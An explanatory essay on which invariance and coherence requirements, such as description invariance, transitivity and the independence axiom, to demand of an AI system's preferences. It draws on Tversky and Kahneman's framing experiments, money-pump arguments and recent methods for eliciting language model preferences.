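# Which invariance and coherence requirements to demand of an AI system's preferences

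## Preferences, frames and the requirements in dispute

A framing effect is a difference in judgment or choice that arises when people are given two different descriptions of the same thing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the term to the study of decisions in 1981, and experimenters have since run hundreds of studies on it. In decision theory, the formal study of how an agent should choose given what it values and believes, preferences are rational only if they meet certain consistency requirements, and framing effects seem to violate one of them. Researchers have long disputed whether this violation is a mistake, and whether rationality demands several related requirements.

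The dispute now has a practical side. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparks of Rationality* that people increasingly use language models as "decision engines" in hiring, healthcare and economic judgment. A developer who wants such a system to choose consistently has to decide which kinds of consistency to require.

### Two standard framing problems

A widely used problem describes a new treatment for a rare and sometimes fatal disease. Some participants read that 85% of patients who undergo the treatment survive at least five years, and others read that 15% die within five years. The rest of the story is identical. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who see the survival figure rate the treatment more highly. Psychologists call this attribute framing: the wording varies along one dimension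 of one object, and the rating moves towards whichever end of that dimension the wording mentions.

The other problem comes from Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 article *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, which introduced the term. Respondents imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease outbreak that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between programs A and B to combat it, and a separate group of 155 chose between C and D.

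| Program | Consequence as worded | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| A (gain frame) | 200 people will be saved | 72% |
| B (gain frame) | 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that no one will be | 28% |
| C (loss frame) | 400 people will die | 22% |
| D (loss frame) | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will | 78% |

With 600 lives at risk, A seems equivalent to C, and B to D. Every program has an expected 200 survivors. Yet most people choose the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved and the gamble when they are described as lives lost, a pattern known as risky-choice framing. The respondents were students, though Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Because different people answered the two versions, the percentages don't show how many individuals would contradict themselves. When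 McKenzie and colleagues gave slightly modified versions of both problems to the same people, about 20% of those who had passed a comprehension question switched.

Two statements are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is. The survival and mortality figures are equivalent in this sense, since 85% of patients survive five years if and only if 15% do not. Most writers also treat the paired descriptions of the disease programs as equivalent, although some deny that "200 people will be saved" implies that the other 400 will die.

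Tversky and Kahneman used "decision frame" for a decision-maker's whole conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies in a choice. That conception depends partly on how the choice is worded and partly on the decision-maker's habits and norms. Experimenters control mostly the wording, so a narrower sense fits their work, in which a frame is one of several wordings of the same option or outcome.

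### The requirements

A preference relation records how an agent ranks options two at a time. The notation x ≻ y means that the agent prefers x to y, and x ~ y means that it is indifferent between them. A relation can also leave a pair unranked. If a relation over a finite set of options ranks every pair and is transitive, so that its rankings never form a circle, one can give each option a number, its utility, such that U(x) > U(y) exactly when x ≻ y. Only the order of the numbers matters at this stage, so any rescaling that keeps the order works equally well.

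Seven requirements on preferences and choices come up repeatedly in the dispute.

| Requirement | What it demands | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Description invariance | Equivalent descriptions of the options lead to the same choice | Accepting a treatment with "85% survival" and refusing it with "15% mortality" |
| Procedure invariance | Different ways of eliciting a preference give the same ranking | Choosing the safer of two bets but putting a higher price on the riskier one |
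| Menu independence (independence of irrelevant alternatives) | Adding an option does not change the ranking of the others | Preferring camera X to camera Y until a shop adds a worse version of Y, then preferring Y |
| Transitivity | An agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea |
| Completeness | For any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent | Having no ranking between a hat and $15, and still none between the hat and $16 |
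| Independence axiom | A preference between A and B survives when each is mixed, at the same probability, with the same third prospect | Preferring a trip to Rome over one to Oslo, but a 50% chance of Oslo over a 50% chance of Rome |
| Avoidance of dominated options | The agent never takes an option that is worse than an available alternative in some respect or state and better in none | Taking a bet that wins $240 or loses $760 when another, on the same draw, wins $250 or loses $750 |

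Completeness is the requirement that readers most easily misjudge, because an unranked pair looks like a tie. If more money is better, someone who is exactly indifferent between the hat and $15 must prefer $15.01 to the hat, since any improvement breaks a true tie. Someone who values the hat at "somewhere between ten and twenty dollars" can still have no preference when the offer rises from $15 to $16. That person can pick one if pressed, so being able to choose doesn't prove that someone has a complete ranking.

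Description invariance is a prominent requirement, but Grüne-Yanoff (2016), in *Framing*, points out that the standard systems of axioms, from von Neumann and Morgenstern's in 1944 onwards, contain no explicit axiom that the ordinary framing cases would break. The axioms govern preferences over objects such as probability distributions over outcomes. Two wordings that pick out the same distribution therefore describe a single object, and the requirement holds without being stated. The economist Kenneth Arrow later stated it under the name of extensionality: an agent's choice depends on the set of opportunities, however that set is described.

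Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, ranked four of the requirements by appeal. They put the independence axiom (which they called cancellation) lowest, because many theorists had already given it up, and transitivity next lowest. Dominance and invariance seemed essential to them.

A different division matters more for deciding what a breach proves. An observer can identify a dominated choice from what the agent took and what else was on offer, knowing only what counts as better in each respect, for instance that more money beats less. Finding a breach of the other six requirements takes a comparison between what the agent does in one situation and what it does, or would do, in another. Picking program A is unobjectionable by itself, and so is picking program D, but the combination is a breach. McKenzie and colleagues call description invariance,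 procedure invariance and menu independence "coherence norms" for this reason, since they require choices to fit together but don't specify which choice to make.

These norms appeal to experimenters, who seldom know which option would serve a participant best but can easily see when two answers disagree. Concluding that one of the answers was a mistake takes further assumptions, however. McKenzie and colleagues identify two, that the agent's preferences are complete and that the wording itself carries no relevant information. The rule against dominated options requires neither assumption.

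Invariance and coherence requirements are connected, because choices that look harmless one at a time can add up to a dominated combination. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When another 86 people saw these two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one.

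### What "preference" means for a language model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes by drawing from those probabilities. When researchers speak of its preferences, they usually mean a pattern in its answers to forced choices, which are questions that require it to pick one of two options and don't let it say that neither is preferred.

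The procedure in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) has become a common starting point. The researchers describe two states of the world to the model, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, label them A and B, and tell it to answer with only the letter of the one it would prefer. Because the answer can vary between samples, they typically run each prompt ten times. They also swap the order of the two outcomes and pool the results. If the model picks the parrot eight times out of ten in one order and six out of ten in the other, the estimated probability of choosing it is 0.7.

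From many such pairs they fit a utility to each outcome, treating it as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The predicted probability that x beats y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal means give 0.5. A gap in means as large as the square root in the denominator gives about 0.84. If one set of utilities predicts the answers well, Mazeika and colleagues call the preferences coherent.

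Later work has varied almost every part of this design. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) presents each pair in both orders, under four rewordings of the question, with randomly assigned labels. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) compares the model's answers with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) has models carry out the tasks they pick. This brings the test closer to what economists call revealed preference, which is inferred from action, as opposed to stated preference.

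Researchers can also skip the sampling and read the probabilities that the model gives to "A" and "B" as the first token of its reply. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) does this, treating a single output token as the revealed preference. One query then gives the strength of a preference as well as its direction, but the first token can point to a different option from the one the model goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token readings heavily misrepresent the text answers of models trained to follow instructions, and that they depend more on the format of the prompt. If people will use a model through its written answers, those answers seem better to measure. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), which reviews this literature, adds that models can favour a particular option label regardless of the option's content.

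Swapping the order of the options is meant to deal with that last problem, but only partly does. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, compare the situation to a student who always marks the first answer without reading the question. An examiner who reverses the options on half the papers will give this student a score of exactly 50% and may conclude that the student is unbiased. On one of their dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in 20 out of 20 draws under both orders, so its average across the two orders was 0.50.

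Mazeika and colleagues had noticed the same habit and interpreted it as expressing indifference, because counting it as 50–50 made their utility models fit better. Won and colleagues reject that kind of inference. When they moved from the standard subscription client to a setup that allowed full reasoning, the share of dilemmas on which Opus stuck to one letter fell from 61% to 22%. That drop is hard to explain if Opus had a settled indifference on all of those dilemmas. It is safer to report how often a model repeats the letter, alongside the average.

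Forced choice also hides cases where a model has no ranking between two options, or where its answer would depend on details the prompt leaves out, because the model must still produce a letter. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) therefore let models reply "Equal Preference" or "Depends", and in abstract comparisons of values all 24 models used those replies at least 48% of the time.

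All these methods measure behaviour. Chawla and colleagues use "preference" to mean only that a model's choices look as if some ordering had generated them, and they make no claim about the mechanism. If a model chooses one option over another with probability 0.7, that might reflect one noisy ranking or a mixture of two firm ones. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the preferences belong to the persona a model adopts, which a different prompt could replace. A ranking from one test also doesn't reliably carry over to another setting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences inferred from elicitation tasks do not consistently account for how models play strategic games.

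### Which breaches are faults?

It is still open which of the seven requirements an agent ought to meet. That depends on which violations show that something has gone wrong, either because a choice was worse than an available alternative by the standards it was supposed to serve, or because something irrelevant, such as the letter attached to an option, determined the answer.

Tversky and Kahneman hold that invariance binds every rational agent, so a preference that reverses between equivalent descriptions is a fault whatever the agent values. Some critics reply that the supposedly equivalent descriptions differ in meaning, for example because people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". Others, including Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, accept the logical equivalence but argue that a speaker's choice of words is evidence. Two frames may then not be information equivalent, because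 a listener can infer something relevant to the choice from the use of one that they can't infer from the use of the other. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of ground beef, where "75% lean" suggests that beef is typically less lean and "25% fat" suggests that it is typically less fatty.

Other critics question completeness. An agent whose values leave two options unranked may switch between them when the wording changes without ever choosing a worse one. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further, arguing that a rational agent can value the same outcome differently under two descriptions, and that being able to move between those descriptions is part of reasoning well about a hard choice.

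## The case for strict invariance and full coherence

A patient's chances are the same whether the doctor talks about surviving or about dying, so a choice that ought to depend on those chances shouldn't change with the doctor's phrasing. In their 1986 article, Tversky and Kahneman applied this requirement, called invariance, to any two descriptions that the decision-maker would recognise on reflection as the same problem. Both descriptions should lead to the same choice, even if the person never reflects.

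Tversky and Kahneman also pointed out that counterexamples by Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg had led many theorists to abandon the independence axiom, and that some had abandoned transitivity to account for regret. But they thought theorists had to keep dominance and invariance. They argued that people do violate invariance, but that "no adequate prescriptive theory should permit its violation."

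A classroom example from the economist Thomas Schelling makes the demand for invariance hard to resist. A tax code can treat the childless household as the normal case and give families with two children an exemption. Schelling's students rejected a larger exemption for rich families than for poor ones. The code can also treat the two-child family as normal and charge childless households a premium, and the students wanted rich childless households to pay a larger premium than poor ones. But the exemption and the premium are two names for the same difference in tax. That difference can't be both larger for the rich and no larger, so no government could carry out both judgments.

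Wording can also affect which treatment someone gets. In a lung-cancer problem from the same article, 18% of respondents preferred radiation to surgery when they read survival figures, and 44% did when they read the same outcomes stated as deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients.

But intuition alone will not persuade someone who thinks that a change of wording can matter, so defenders of strict consistency also try to show that an agent who breaks their requirements can end up worse off by its own standards.

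### The paired gambles

The problem with two simultaneous decisions, in which most respondents picked a dominated combination, turns an inconsistency into a measurable loss. Tversky and Kahneman reported these shares for the separate decisions:

| Decision | Sure thing | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | A: gain $240 (84%) | B: 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing (16%) |
| Losses | C: lose $750 (13%) | D: 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing (87%) |

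Each majority choice looks reasonable alone. People often accept a little less money to avoid a risk when they stand to gain, and take a risk when it might let them escape a loss. Together, the two popular choices, A and D, give a gain of $240 if D loses nothing and a loss of $760 if D loses $1,000. Subtracting the $750 loss in C from each result of B gives the unpopular pair a gain of $250 or a loss of $750, with the same chances.

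Choosing B and C leaves a person $10 better off than choosing A and D, whether the luck is good or bad. Both combinations contain the same gamble, a one-in-four chance of a result $1,000 better than the alternative. A respondent who chooses A gives up $10 of average winnings to avoid that gamble, then takes it on anyway by choosing D. No attitude to risk can justify this, so cautious and reckless people alike should prefer B and C, as did everyone who was shown the combined outcomes.

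People seem to have handled the decisions separately. If they had answered each one without regard to the other, 73% (84% of 87%) would have picked both A and D, and 73% did. A scaled-down version with real payoffs produced a similar pattern.

McKenzie and colleagues accept that the popular pair is an error, but they doubt that it matters much outside the laboratory. Tversky and Kahneman calibrated the amounts precisely to make the popular pair slightly worse, and it is unclear how often such pairs occur in life. Tversky and Kahneman suspected, however, that people make many concurrent decisions in isolation, such as when choosing investments. That worry applies with some force to AI systems. A company that sends each decision to a language model in a separate query recreates the conditions of the experiment, because the model can't add up choices that aren't in the same query.

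Another of their problems involves a single choice between two lotteries that depended on the colour of a marble. One participant in ten would play for real money. In the first version, Tversky and Kahneman listed five colours, and one lottery was at least as good as the other on every colour. For example, it paid $45 instead of $30 on green and lost $10 instead of $15 on blue. All 88 respondents chose it. For another 124 people, they merged colours that had equal payoffs, without changing any amount or probability. The worse lottery now had two winning colours and one losing colour, the better one had the reverse, and 58% chose the worse lottery.

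Here a change of description leads people to choose a dominated option, and an observer can tell which of the two answers is wrong without knowing people's attitudes to risk. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that people obey dominance when they can see it and often violate it when they can't. This finding supports invariance as a practical rule. An agent that converted every problem into a standard form before evaluating it, such as a list of total payoffs with their probabilities, would avoid both mistakes.

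### Money pumps for cycles

A related argument applies to preferences that run in a circle. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) introduces it with a job offer in 1955. A candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only a little salary. But the candidate prefers C to A when comparing them directly, because the $1,000 gap seems large.

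The dean exploits this in three trades at $20 each:

1. The candidate holds A, prefers C, and pays $20 to swap.
2. The candidate holds C, prefers B, and pays $20 to swap.
3. The candidate holds B, prefers A, and pays $20 to swap.

The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

This version isn't very convincing, because it works only if the candidate never looks ahead. Suppose the candidate knows there will be exactly three offers. Reasoning backwards, the candidate can predict that accepting the second trade would lead to accepting the third and ending up with A, while refusing the second means keeping C, which the candidate prefers. So the candidate makes the first trade, refuses the second and keeps C, having paid once for something worth the price.

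Gustafsson responds by putting the payment first. In his Upfront Money Pump, the dean announces a sequence of three offers and makes each later offer only if the candidate refuses the one before.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | The candidate's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $20 to keep A and end the matter | A, minus $20 | Offer 2, and so B | Accepts |
| 2. Swap A for B | B | Offer 3, and so C | Would accept |
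| 3. Swap A for C | C | A | Would accept |

The table is easiest to follow from the bottom. At the third offer, the candidate would take C over A, so the second offer is a choice between B and C. The candidate would take B, so the first offer is a choice between B and A minus $20. The candidate prefers A to B by enough to pay the $20, and does so, although refusing all three offers would have left the candidate with A for free.

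Here the agent loses money because it accurately predicts later choices. If its preferences stay the same when every option improves by a small sum, Gustafsson can lengthen the series until the agent pays more than $1,000,000.

Cyclic preferences also cause trouble when no one is exploiting them. If A, B and C are all available, the usual advice to pick an option that nothing else beats can't be followed, because each one loses to another.

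### From cycles to the independence axiom

Under expected-utility theory, an agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total. This requires preferences that satisfy both transitivity and the independence axiom, the second of which many people violate.

In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 78% of respondents preferred a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45. When both probabilities were divided by four, 58% of another group preferred a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. An agent with both preferences violates the independence axiom, because each option in the second pair is equivalent to a 25% chance of getting the matching option in the first pair and a 75% chance of getting nothing. Some individuals do have both preferences. In a medical version with the same ratio of probabilities, 65%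 of 72 physicians chose the treatment that was certain to work, and 64% of those physicians switched to the riskier treatment when neither was certain.

Gustafsson's pump for independence uses the fact that such an agent disagrees with its own later choice. In a version with Tversky and Kahneman's amounts, the agent holds a ticket for a two-stage game. It has a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, which gives an 80% chance of $45, so its overall chance of winning $45 is 20%. An exploiter offers to leave if the agent pays ten cents. If the agent refuses and then reaches the second stage, the exploiter will offer to exchange the remaining gamble for a sure $30.

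The agent knows it would accept that exchange, because it prefers the sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45. Refusing to pay now would therefore mean swapping the ticket for a 25% chance of $30. The agent prefers a 20% chance of $45 to that, so it pays the ten cents to keep the ticket as it is. Whatever the outcome, it ends up ten cents poorer than if it had refused both offers, which would have left it with the same ticket.

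The pump works only on agents that work out the overall probabilities. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the same gambles as a two-stage game and asked people to choose before it started, 74% took the $30. People who think this way would welcome the exploiter's later offer, so they would have no reason to pay to avoid it. They escape the pump because of a framing effect, since the two-stage game offers the same chances as the single-stage choice in which only 42% took the $30.

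Gustafsson needs further principles, including transitivity and completeness, to reach the stronger version of independence that expected-utility theory requires. He defends completeness with a separate money pump that rests on more contestable assumptions. The remaining axiom, continuity, rules out treating one outcome as infinitely more important than another, and his argument for it is not quite a money pump. His case is therefore strongest against cycles and the plainest breaches of independence, and weaker as a defense of expected-utility theory as a whole.

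### Assumptions and replies

The pumps work only against an agent of a certain kind, and only if one accepts certain principles about rationality:

- The agent knows every offer in advance. If it didn't, the exploiter might simply know more, and losing to a better-informed trader is no sign of irrationality.
- The agent uses backward induction, which means predicting its choice at the last offer and working back from there.
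- At each point the agent considers only what it can still get. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability. Past choices and past plans carry no weight.
- A strict preference has a margin, so an agent that prefers A to B would give up some amount, perhaps a tiny one, to have A.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- If preferences would force such a payment in any possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, however unlikely the exploiter is.

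An obvious objection to backward induction is that an agent that has just made a foolish choice may have no reason to trust itself to choose well next time. This doesn't matter much in the Upfront Money Pump, because the agent pays at the first offer and never reaches the later ones. Gustafsson only needs to assume that the agent stays rational, and expects to stay rational, at points it can reach without making a mistake.

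Another way out is to redescribe the outcomes. The candidate might say that having A after paying is worse than B if A was available for free, even though A minus $20 is normally better than B. Gustafsson replies that if agents could split outcomes without limit, no sequence of choices would violate any requirement. He would treat two outcomes as different only if a rational agent may care about the difference. That seems right, but the argument then depends on a view about what an agent may reasonably care about, and that view can't come from the axioms.

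The restriction also keeps some agents from being wrongly judged incoherent. Someone may prefer staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to climbing mountains, and climbing mountains to staying at home, because refusing the mountains would be cowardly. These preferences seem to form a cycle, but the cycle disappears once staying at home out of cowardice is counted as a different outcome from simply staying at home. An evaluator who finds a cycle in a language model's pairwise choices should check whether an option similarly differs between comparisons before calling the cycle a fault.

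The reply that matters most for AI systems is resolute choice, the policy of making a plan and sticking to it. A resolute candidate decides at the start to refuse all three offers, refuses them, and keeps A and the $20. Gustafsson distinguishes several versions and rejects them all. If the agent still prefers to deviate when the time comes to act, he thinks following the plan is irrational, since its preferences are supposed to include everything it cares about. If making the plan changes the agent's preferences, the original ones were at fault after all. If making the plan removes the agent's ability to deviate, then committing itself in this way is an option the original problem didn't include, and the exploiter could charge for it.

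These replies are effective if the question is whether the preferences are rational, but less so for a developer who mainly wants to prevent losses. A developer can fix a system's policy before anyone tries to exploit it, and a rule such as "never pay for what you could keep for free" may be easier to install than a complete and transitive ranking of everything. Gustafsson is criticizing the structure of the preferences, and he would say that a system that needs such a rule has defective preferences. The developer could agree and still find the rule sufficient for preventing losses.

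Another objection is that money pumps would also count against simply preferring more money to less. An exploiter could offer someone with that preference a little more money at each of infinitely many steps, on the condition that anyone who accepts every offer must return it all and pay a penalty. That person seems bound to accept each offer and so to lose money. Gustafsson answers that an agent with foresight couldn't be rationally required to accept every offer, because it would see at the first step that doing so leads to the penalty. He admits that the agent will still miss out on a sure gain, since wherever it stops it could have had more. He therefore treats only actual exploitation as a sign of irrationality, which seems sensible.

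### Will capable AI agents become coherent?

Some writers on AI turn the exploitation argument into a prediction. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently capable AI systems would tend to become expected-utility maximisers, because inconsistent preferences waste resources and a system that can modify itself has a reason to remove the waste. Competition between systems, or training that rewards good results, might have the same effect without self-modification. Once a system's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, it provably ranks its options as if by expected utility.

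If the prediction is right and a system becomes coherent as it becomes more capable, developers have less to decide. They should worry mostly about the system's utilities, since a perfectly coherent agent can have terrible goals.

The money-pump argument doesn't establish this prediction, though. Gustafsson says he isn't trying to show that acyclic preferences are useful or that cyclic ones are likely to do harm. His argument only requires that a pump be possible, but training and competition act on losses that actually happen. A system that is never offered the Upfront Money Pump gets no pressure from it to change its preferences, and a system that is offered it can learn to refuse that kind of deal without reorganising them.

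Economists had long made a similar prediction about people, that incentives, learning and competition would remove irrational choices. Tversky and Kahneman argued in 1986 that people learn effectively only when feedback is accurate and quick. Often the results come late, and people can't tell which action caused them or what a different decision would have brought. Competition doesn't reliably remove irrational choices either. They cited research on racetrack betting in which the market for bets on the winner was efficient, but bettors consistently underestimated the chance that a favourite would come second or third, even though there was money to be made from that mistake.

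AI training meets these conditions for learning in some areas but not others. A system that trades or writes software can get fast, accurate feedback on millions of attempts, so it may well stop making choices that lose money or break programs. There may be no agreed result to learn from on questions such as how to weigh privacy against safety. Pressure towards coherence is therefore likely to be uneven, and a model could be very consistent about money while its value judgments still varied with the wording of the question.

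The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has raised a different objection, that the prediction may have little content. If outcomes can include the whole history of what an agent does, then any behaviour, even random twitching, maximises some utility function, namely one that assigns the highest value to exactly that history. The prediction is informative only if we restrict what the utilities can be about, for example to money or the final state of the world. Gustafsson needed a similar restriction to stop agents from explaining away their losses. But such a restriction also makes the prediction easier to doubt, because a capable agent may care about how it acts as well as about what results.

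Pressure to avoid wasting resources also need not make an agent's preferences complete. An expected utility maximiser ranks every pair of options, but an agent can refuse all losing deals while leaving some pairs unranked. It is reasonable to expect capable agents to avoid losses that they meet often and can recognise, but there is little evidence for expecting more than that.

### Do people want invariance on reflection?

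Defenders of invariance have also appealed to what people want. Daniel Kahneman later wrote that he and Tversky had stopped trying to settle in the abstract whether two problems are the same. Instead, the decision-maker should consider both and judge whether the differences are important enough to justify different choices. Inconsistency would then be a failure by the person's own standards.

Kahneman and Tversky believed that people would usually judge in favour of consistency. In *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984), they wrote that respondents who had answered both versions of the disease problem were typically puzzled by their conflicting answers. These respondents still wanted to play safe when the outcomes were described as lives saved and to gamble when they were described as lives lost, but they also wanted to be consistent. Framing effects therefore resembled visual illusions, which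 persist even when people know better. But McKenzie and colleagues point out that Kahneman and Tversky never published data on how many people felt this way.

The psychologist Deborah Frisch had noticed that the term "framing effect" presupposes that people regard the two versions as equivalent, and in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects* she set out to test whether they do. In a 1993 paper, she looked at participants who had answered the two versions of the disease problem differently. According to McKenzie and colleagues, 69% of them agreed in one experiment that the versions should be treated the same, but only 47% did in another. So about a third to a half of the people who switched saw nothing wrong with it.

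McKenzie and colleagues, who report three experiments, went further and gave people arguments. The idea goes back to Paul Slovic and Tversky, who proposed in 1974 that people should accept a truly rational principle more readily the better they understand it.

In the first, participants read about a patient who was considering a new treatment. The doctor could say either that 80% of patients are cured or that 20% remain sick, and a pie chart showed that the two statements were equivalent. Participants judged whether being influenced by the doctor's wording would be a mistake or in the patient's best interest. Before judging, some read an argument that both descriptions carry the same information, some read that doctors tend to choose negative words for results they consider poor, and the rest read both arguments or neither. Just over half thought that being influenced would be in the patient's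 best interest, and the arguments made no significant difference.

In the second experiment, each participant rated twice how lean some ground beef was compared with other beef on the market, once when the label read "85% lean" and once when it read "15% fat", and 45% gave different ratings. When participants then saw the two descriptions side by side and could change their ratings, only 15% did, mostly to make them match. They next rated how reasonable it was to answer differently, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6, and later did so again after reading arguments for both sides.

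| Group | Reasonableness before the arguments | After the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Those who had rated the beef differently | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Those who had rated it the same | 3.3 | 4.4 |

Only 2% revised their ratings of the beef after hearing the arguments. On average, people considered it somewhat unreasonable to give different answers, but those who had done so found it slightly reasonable. Hearing both sides moved people a little away from invariance.

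The third experiment used a modified version of the disease problem. The sure option was chosen by 71% of participants in the gain version and 55% in the loss version. Participants also rated how reasonable it was to answer the two versions differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 0.4, just on the reasonable side, with 1.3 among those who had switched and 0.1 among the others. This time the argument against invariance was that a hard problem allows more than one sensible perspective, such as making sure that some people survive or preserving the chance that everyone does. Neither this argument nor the one for invariance had much effect.

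These results undermine the claim that people who show framing effects generally wish they didn't, but they don't show that the effects are rational. People who have just given two different answers have a motive to defend them. The third experiment's results also cover only the 53% of participants who passed a demanding comprehension question. The beef experiment is a weak test of the strict view, because participants judged how the beef compared with other beef, and the wording of a label might be a clue to that. McKenzie and colleagues warn that the effect of the arguments may depend on their exact wording.

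Other evidence points the opposite way. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) paid participants to report which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The participants then chose among lotteries. If their choices conflicted with an axiom they had endorsed, they could reconsider. Many wanted to follow the standard axioms and revised their choices to fit them.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the order of events. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants saw a general rule first and then a choice that broke it, while McKenzie and colleagues' participants read an argument for the rule after they had already answered. The rules also differed. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested axioms for choices among lotteries, such as transitivity, which people might accept while denying that a change of wording is always irrelevant. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*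 (2026) counts only a handful of studies that try to separate mistakes from deliberate breaches, and notes that the main approaches all involve some "education" or "preaching".

Endorsement may also not prove much. Decision theorists understand these principles better than anyone and still disagree about them. A language model's endorsement is even weaker evidence, because a developer can train the model to endorse or reject invariance without changing how it chooses.

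### How far the arguments reach

The dominance results are the most secure part of the case. Someone who chooses A and D, or the worse marble lottery, could have had more money with the same chances. But ordinary framing effects don't involve a dominated choice. In the disease problem, neither the sure option nor the gamble dominates the other, and when different people answer the two versions, no one has made a combination of choices to criticise.

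An agent whose preferences depend on framing may be vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose it would pay to switch from the gamble to the sure program whenever the outcomes are described as lives saved, and pay to switch back whenever they are described as deaths. Someone who controlled the wording could alternate the descriptions, collect a fee for each switch and leave the agent with the option it started with. This vulnerability is a defect, at least if the agent learns nothing from the change in wording.

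But the pump works only if the agent will pay the fees. An agent whose choice between the two programs changes with the description, but who would pay nothing to switch, loses nothing. In a forced-choice experiment, its answers can be identical to those of the agent that pays. To tell the two agents apart, an experimenter has to offer trades for a fee, or make the option each agent picks slightly worse and see whether the agent still picks it.

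## The view that the two wordings differ in meaning

The charge of inconsistency, and any money pump built on it, depends on the two versions of the disease problem describing the same programs. A reader who takes "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" to describe different outcomes can prefer the first to the gamble and the gamble to the second without breaking any requirement, just as someone can consistently accept a job at one salary and refuse it at a lower one. Several psychologists and linguists think many people read the problem this way because of how number words work in ordinary conversation.

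### How "200" can mean "at least 200"

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners learn more from an utterance than its words literally state. Listeners expect speakers to follow certain maxims: to give as much information as the conversation needs, to say only what they have evidence for, to stay relevant and to be clear. If someone reports that some of the guests have left, the report is literally true even if all of them have. But a speaker who knew that all had left would have said "all", so the listener concludes that some guests are still there. Grice called this kind of unstated meaning an implicature. The speaker can cancel it without self-contradiction by adding "in fact, all of them have".

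The linguists Laurence Horn and Stephen Levinson treat number words in a similar way. On their theory, "200 people will be saved" literally means that at least 200 will be, and listeners reach "exactly 200" through an implicature. The philosopher Sarah Fisher describes the reasoning in *Rationalising Framing Effects* (2020), and it has roughly these steps:

1. The sentence states that at least 200 people will be saved.
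2. If the speaker knew that the program would save more, the speaker would have said so.
3. The speaker knows how many people the program will save.
4. So it will save exactly 200.

The third step can fail. The figures in the disease problem are estimates of something that hasn't happened yet, so a reader may suppose that nobody knows what will happen to the other 400 people. That reader has no reason to interpret "200" as anything stronger than "at least 200". But readers are also told to assume that the estimates are exact, which favours "exactly 200".

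The lower-bound reading, as researchers call "at least 200", can produce both popular choices. Take a reader who wants as many people as possible to survive, and who gives a 60% probability to exactly 200 people being saved and 40% to 300. This reader expects the sure program to save

0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 300 = 240 people,

against 200 for the gamble, and so chooses the sure program. If the same reader treats "400 people will die" as a minimum too, with a 60% probability of 400 deaths and 40% of 500, the sure program has

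0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 500 = 440 expected deaths,

against 400 for the gamble. Now the gamble is better. The reader has changed programs while pursuing a single aim.

This adjustment can't be applied to the gamble's numbers. The gamble saves either all 600 people or none, and its probabilities of one third and two thirds add up to one, so neither probability can be a minimum. The 40% isn't essential. On the exact reading, the sure program and the gamble tie in expected survivors, so even a small chance of a higher figure will decide the choice for someone who cares only about expected survivors. A reader who also likes or dislikes risk may need a larger chance.

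Fisher points out that the wordings also differ because a person can survive without being saved by a program, for instance by recovering unaided. So "200 people will be saved" leaves open that others will live, unless the reader assumes that everyone the program doesn't save will die.

### Completing the description

The standard description of each sure program mentions only some of the 600 people. In 1995, the psychologist Anton Kühberger tested descriptions that cover everyone, such as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved", and the framing effect disappeared. It reversed when Kühberger mentioned only the people whom the standard wording leaves out, so that the gain version described 400 people not being saved and the loss version described 200 people not dying. This fits the lower-bound reading well, because "at least 400 will not be saved" makes the sure program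 look worse than the gamble, while "at least 200 will not die" makes it look better.

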